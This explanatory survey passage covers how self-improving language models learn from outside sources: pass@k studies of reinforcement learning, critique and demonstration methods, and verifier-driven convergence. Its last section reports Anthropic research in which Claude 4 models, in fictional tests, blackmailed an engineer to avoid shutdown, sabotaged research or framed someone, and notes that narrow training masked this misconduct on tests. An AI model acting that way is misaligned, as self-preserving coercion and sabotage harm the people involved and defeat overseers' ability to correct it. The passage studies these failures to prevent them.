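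Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, give a reason to split training and test tasks by kind. They trained a model to read records of an agent's work and write instructions for its future tasks. If the test had used new cases of the kinds seen in training, the model could have memorised good instructions for each kind and repeated them. They therefore trained it on four kinds of household task and tested it on two others. The agent had one chance at each unseen task, so it couldn't improve by retrying, and they measured progress on a fixed set of held-out tasks. The trained models beat an untrained one on most of the new kinds, and in some cases on a different benchmark.

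Deciding how new a kind of task is takes judgement. For example, one training task was to heat an object and put it somewhere, and one test task was to cool an object and put it somewhere. Shalev and colleagues' procedure also keeps the instructions that score best on the held-out tasks. A team that chooses a version this way needs another set of unused tasks for the final score, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

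The team should also test abilities the system already had, since training on new material can damage them. Suppose a trial produces these results, in percent, with 200 tasks in each row and the source removed.

| Test | Before | Self-review | Extra computation | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, pass@1 | 50 | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| Familiar kinds, pass@100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| New kinds, pass@1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
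| New kinds, pass@100 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 45 |
| Old abilities, pass@1 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 84 |

On familiar tasks, the system became more reliable in every arm, and extra computation accounted for most of what the outside source seemed to add. On new kinds of task, the arm with the outside source led the extra-computation arm by 14 points at pass@100. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is evidence that the outside source widened the range of problems the system can solve. The 5-point deficit on old abilities could be due to chance, but it would justify a larger test. Repeating the whole trial would show how much the results depend on one lucky training run, and retesting after several more rounds would show whether the gain lasts.

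### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over a version of this question in reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, where the only outside objection is that an answer is wrong. Developers had widely assumed that models could learn new ways of reasoning from this training.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, and found that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The next table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model changed during training.

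| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps added 16.4 points to accuracy on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4. Someone watching only the training score would have thought the model was still improving quickly. In a separate comparison on AIME, the original model could solve 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model could solve.

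A plausible explanation is that this training can reward only what the model already produces. If no attempt at a problem succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. If several methods work, training favours the common ones and rare ones may disappear, much as trained attackers settled on a few tricks. Lower variety explains at most part of the result, because when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as random as the original's, it still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts.

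The evidence that training fails to expand the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it shrinks that range. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 on new problems. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would let the trained models overtake the originals.

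Some of the replies object to the amount of training and others to the measure. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe one line of work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Another line of work judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, and found that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning. These findings are compatible with Yue and colleagues'. A few hundred training steps may only make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, while several thousand may enable it to solve new ones, and counting right answers can miss an improvement in how the model reaches them.

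Yue and colleagues did find a method that widened the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by a stronger model scored higher at every number of attempts, including the largest. This suggests that, in a self-improvement loop, a source that can show the system how to solve a problem can add abilities that repeated marking may not.

### Adding demonstrations and critiques to training

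Cai and colleagues tested whether a few demonstrations would be enough. They start from the formula for group-relative advantage, given earlier for trained attackers. If all attempts at a problem fail, none beats the group's average, so every advantage is 0. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

The method first gives the student model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it can solve. It then selects 10 problems the student rarely solves and 10 just beyond that limit. A teacher model writes a solution to each, and the student trains on these 20 examples before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. The process runs three times, each time starting from the student's current ability.

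Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. Individual results varied widely.

| Model and test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
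| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning tripled pass@256 on AIME 2025 and scored slightly higher there than the method with demonstrations. So whether ordinary reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do or widens the range of problems it can solve seems to depend on the model as well as the method. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

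Cai and colleagues also counted the individual problems that models failed on all 256 attempts. The original models failed 538, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 unsolved, including 38 that the originals had solved. Some of these gains and losses are probably luck, and a second set of 256 attempts by the original models would show how much. The counts are also approximate, since one model's benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training but its count is 86.

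The main comparison has no arm that uses the same choice of problems without a teacher, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the demonstrations and how much from practising on problems of the right difficulty.

Critiques are another way to help a model past problems it always fails. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, an early version of this idea, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) added a separate critic to a self-training loop and found more varied solutions to hard problems. They had the author model try ten revisions with each critique, and trained the critic only on critiques for which more than 30% of the revisions were correct.

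In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much critiques help a model that ordinary training no longer improves. Their 7-billion-parameter model still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. When told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected its answers to 7% of those questions. Also giving it the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique, it corrected 55%, although only 60% of those critiques were valid.

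The model made these corrections with the critique in its input. To make them last, the method trains the model to produce the corrected answer from the question alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way and tested without critiques scored about 4.5 points higher on average across eight benchmarks than the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

But outside critiques may not have been necessary. In another experiment, the model wrote its own critiques and still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. With one attempt, it scored 66.7%, 16.7 points higher, a difference of five problems out of 30. Someone who compared outside critiques only with ordinary training would have credited the outside critic with gains that self-criticism can also produce.

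Huang, Cheng and colleagues, whose checklist experiment appears above, came closer to separating the two. In their method, GOLF, the model receives several of its own failed attempts at a problem, with critiques, and tries to write a better answer. If nearly all the original attempts failed, a successful revision replaces one of them in training. On two mathematics contests, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat both the original model and an ordinarily trained version at every number of attempts up to 128.

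They then removed each ingredient in turn. The next table shows how far average performance fell.

| Ingredient removed | Open-ended writing and chat | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside critiques | 18.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| The model's other attempts | 12.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |

Outside critiques helped most in open-ended work, where no answer key exists. In mathematics, the model's own failed attempts helped slightly more than the critiques, even though the critiques drew on the correct answers. This fits the earlier finding that self-judgement works best where answers are easy to check. But these figures are average scores, so they don't show whether the critiques or the failed attempts enabled the model to do tasks it couldn't do before.

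All the pass@*k* gains in these three studies come from contest mathematics, the field in which the models trained. They are good evidence that outside help can enable models to solve harder problems of a familiar kind, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of task. The evidence there is thinner. In one example, a trained habit of testing guesses partly transferred to mathematics.

### When the source becomes the limit

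A system that learns from one outside source for long enough may also learn that source's mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The paper proves that in a simple statistical setting the model ends up with the verifier's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

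Suppose a system has to learn how many minutes a journey takes. The true answer is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the system's initial estimate is 7. The system generates guesses scattered around 7, and the verifier accepts those close enough to 11. It rejects more of the low guesses than the high ones, so the accepted guesses average more than 7. Retraining on them raises the system's estimate, and the process repeats. The estimate stops rising only when the guesses centre on 11, because the verifier then rejects as many high guesses as low ones.

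If each round halves the distance to the verifier's belief, and random noise is ignored, the estimate changes like this:

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Distance from the verifier's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The system improves for two rounds and then gets worse, but it still finishes closer to the truth than it started. If it had started at 9.5, it would have finished further from the truth than it began. If the verifier also marked the final test, its marks would show steady progress throughout, so the answers in a trial must come from neither the system nor its source.

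Yi and colleagues' theorem covers estimates with many components. If $\hat\theta_k$ is the estimate after *k* rounds and $\theta_c$ is the verifier's belief, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + \text{noise}$$

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 (one half in the example). The noise disappears if the number of accepted items keeps growing. The truth doesn't appear in the formula at all. A stricter verifier brings the system to the same place faster.

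Experiments with more complex models gave similar results. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the retrained generator scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving earlier or produced worse images.

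The theorem assumes that the verifier never changes and that the system retrains only on its own accepted output. The limit may not apply when an outside source supplies new documents or test results each round, because the system then has no fixed set of beliefs to converge on. If the source is fixed, such as a single reviewing model, a team can repeat the error-correlation test every few rounds. When the system's errors increasingly match the source's, the system can learn less from it and the loop needs another source.

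Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that knows the exact error of every generated answer and accepts those within a set limit. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, tightening the limit first reduces the final error and then increases it. A very strict verifier leaves few examples to learn from and tends to favour those the system already handled well, especially if the system's answers vary little. Moderate randomness in the answers can therefore help by giving the verifier something better than the system's usual answer to select.

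### Training on cases or on reasons

Objections to a system's conduct raise the same problem of transfer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which it behaved well. About 10,000 such examples reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%, which nearly solved the problem by the usual standard.

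But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. This can be worse than no improvement, because the test no longer reveals a problem that still exists elsewhere. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

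In another set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on three million tokens of these examples matched the result of training on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and also produced the best overall score in a broad audit.

The most important step in making the advice was a final revision, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate on the tests was 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting, so the outside contribution was the constitution and the reasons it gave, rather than a stronger model.

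Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also carried over to situations the documents didn't describe, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values. So what a system learns from a corrected example depends partly on the explanation it already has for such examples.

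Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and they tested mainly small and mid-sized Claude models. Their advice data differed from the test-like cases in its reasons and also covered more varied situations. A loop that receives an objection to its conduct should probably store the reason for the objection, apply that reason to different kinds of cases, and keep the original failure for testing instead of training on copies of it.

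For this kind of lesson, the useful measure is the chance of at least one failure. Pass@*k* is the wrong measure because a model can pass with one success in 256 attempts even if the other 255 include blackmail. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tempting situations and the failures are independent, it has a 92% chance of misbehaving at least once in 256 of them.
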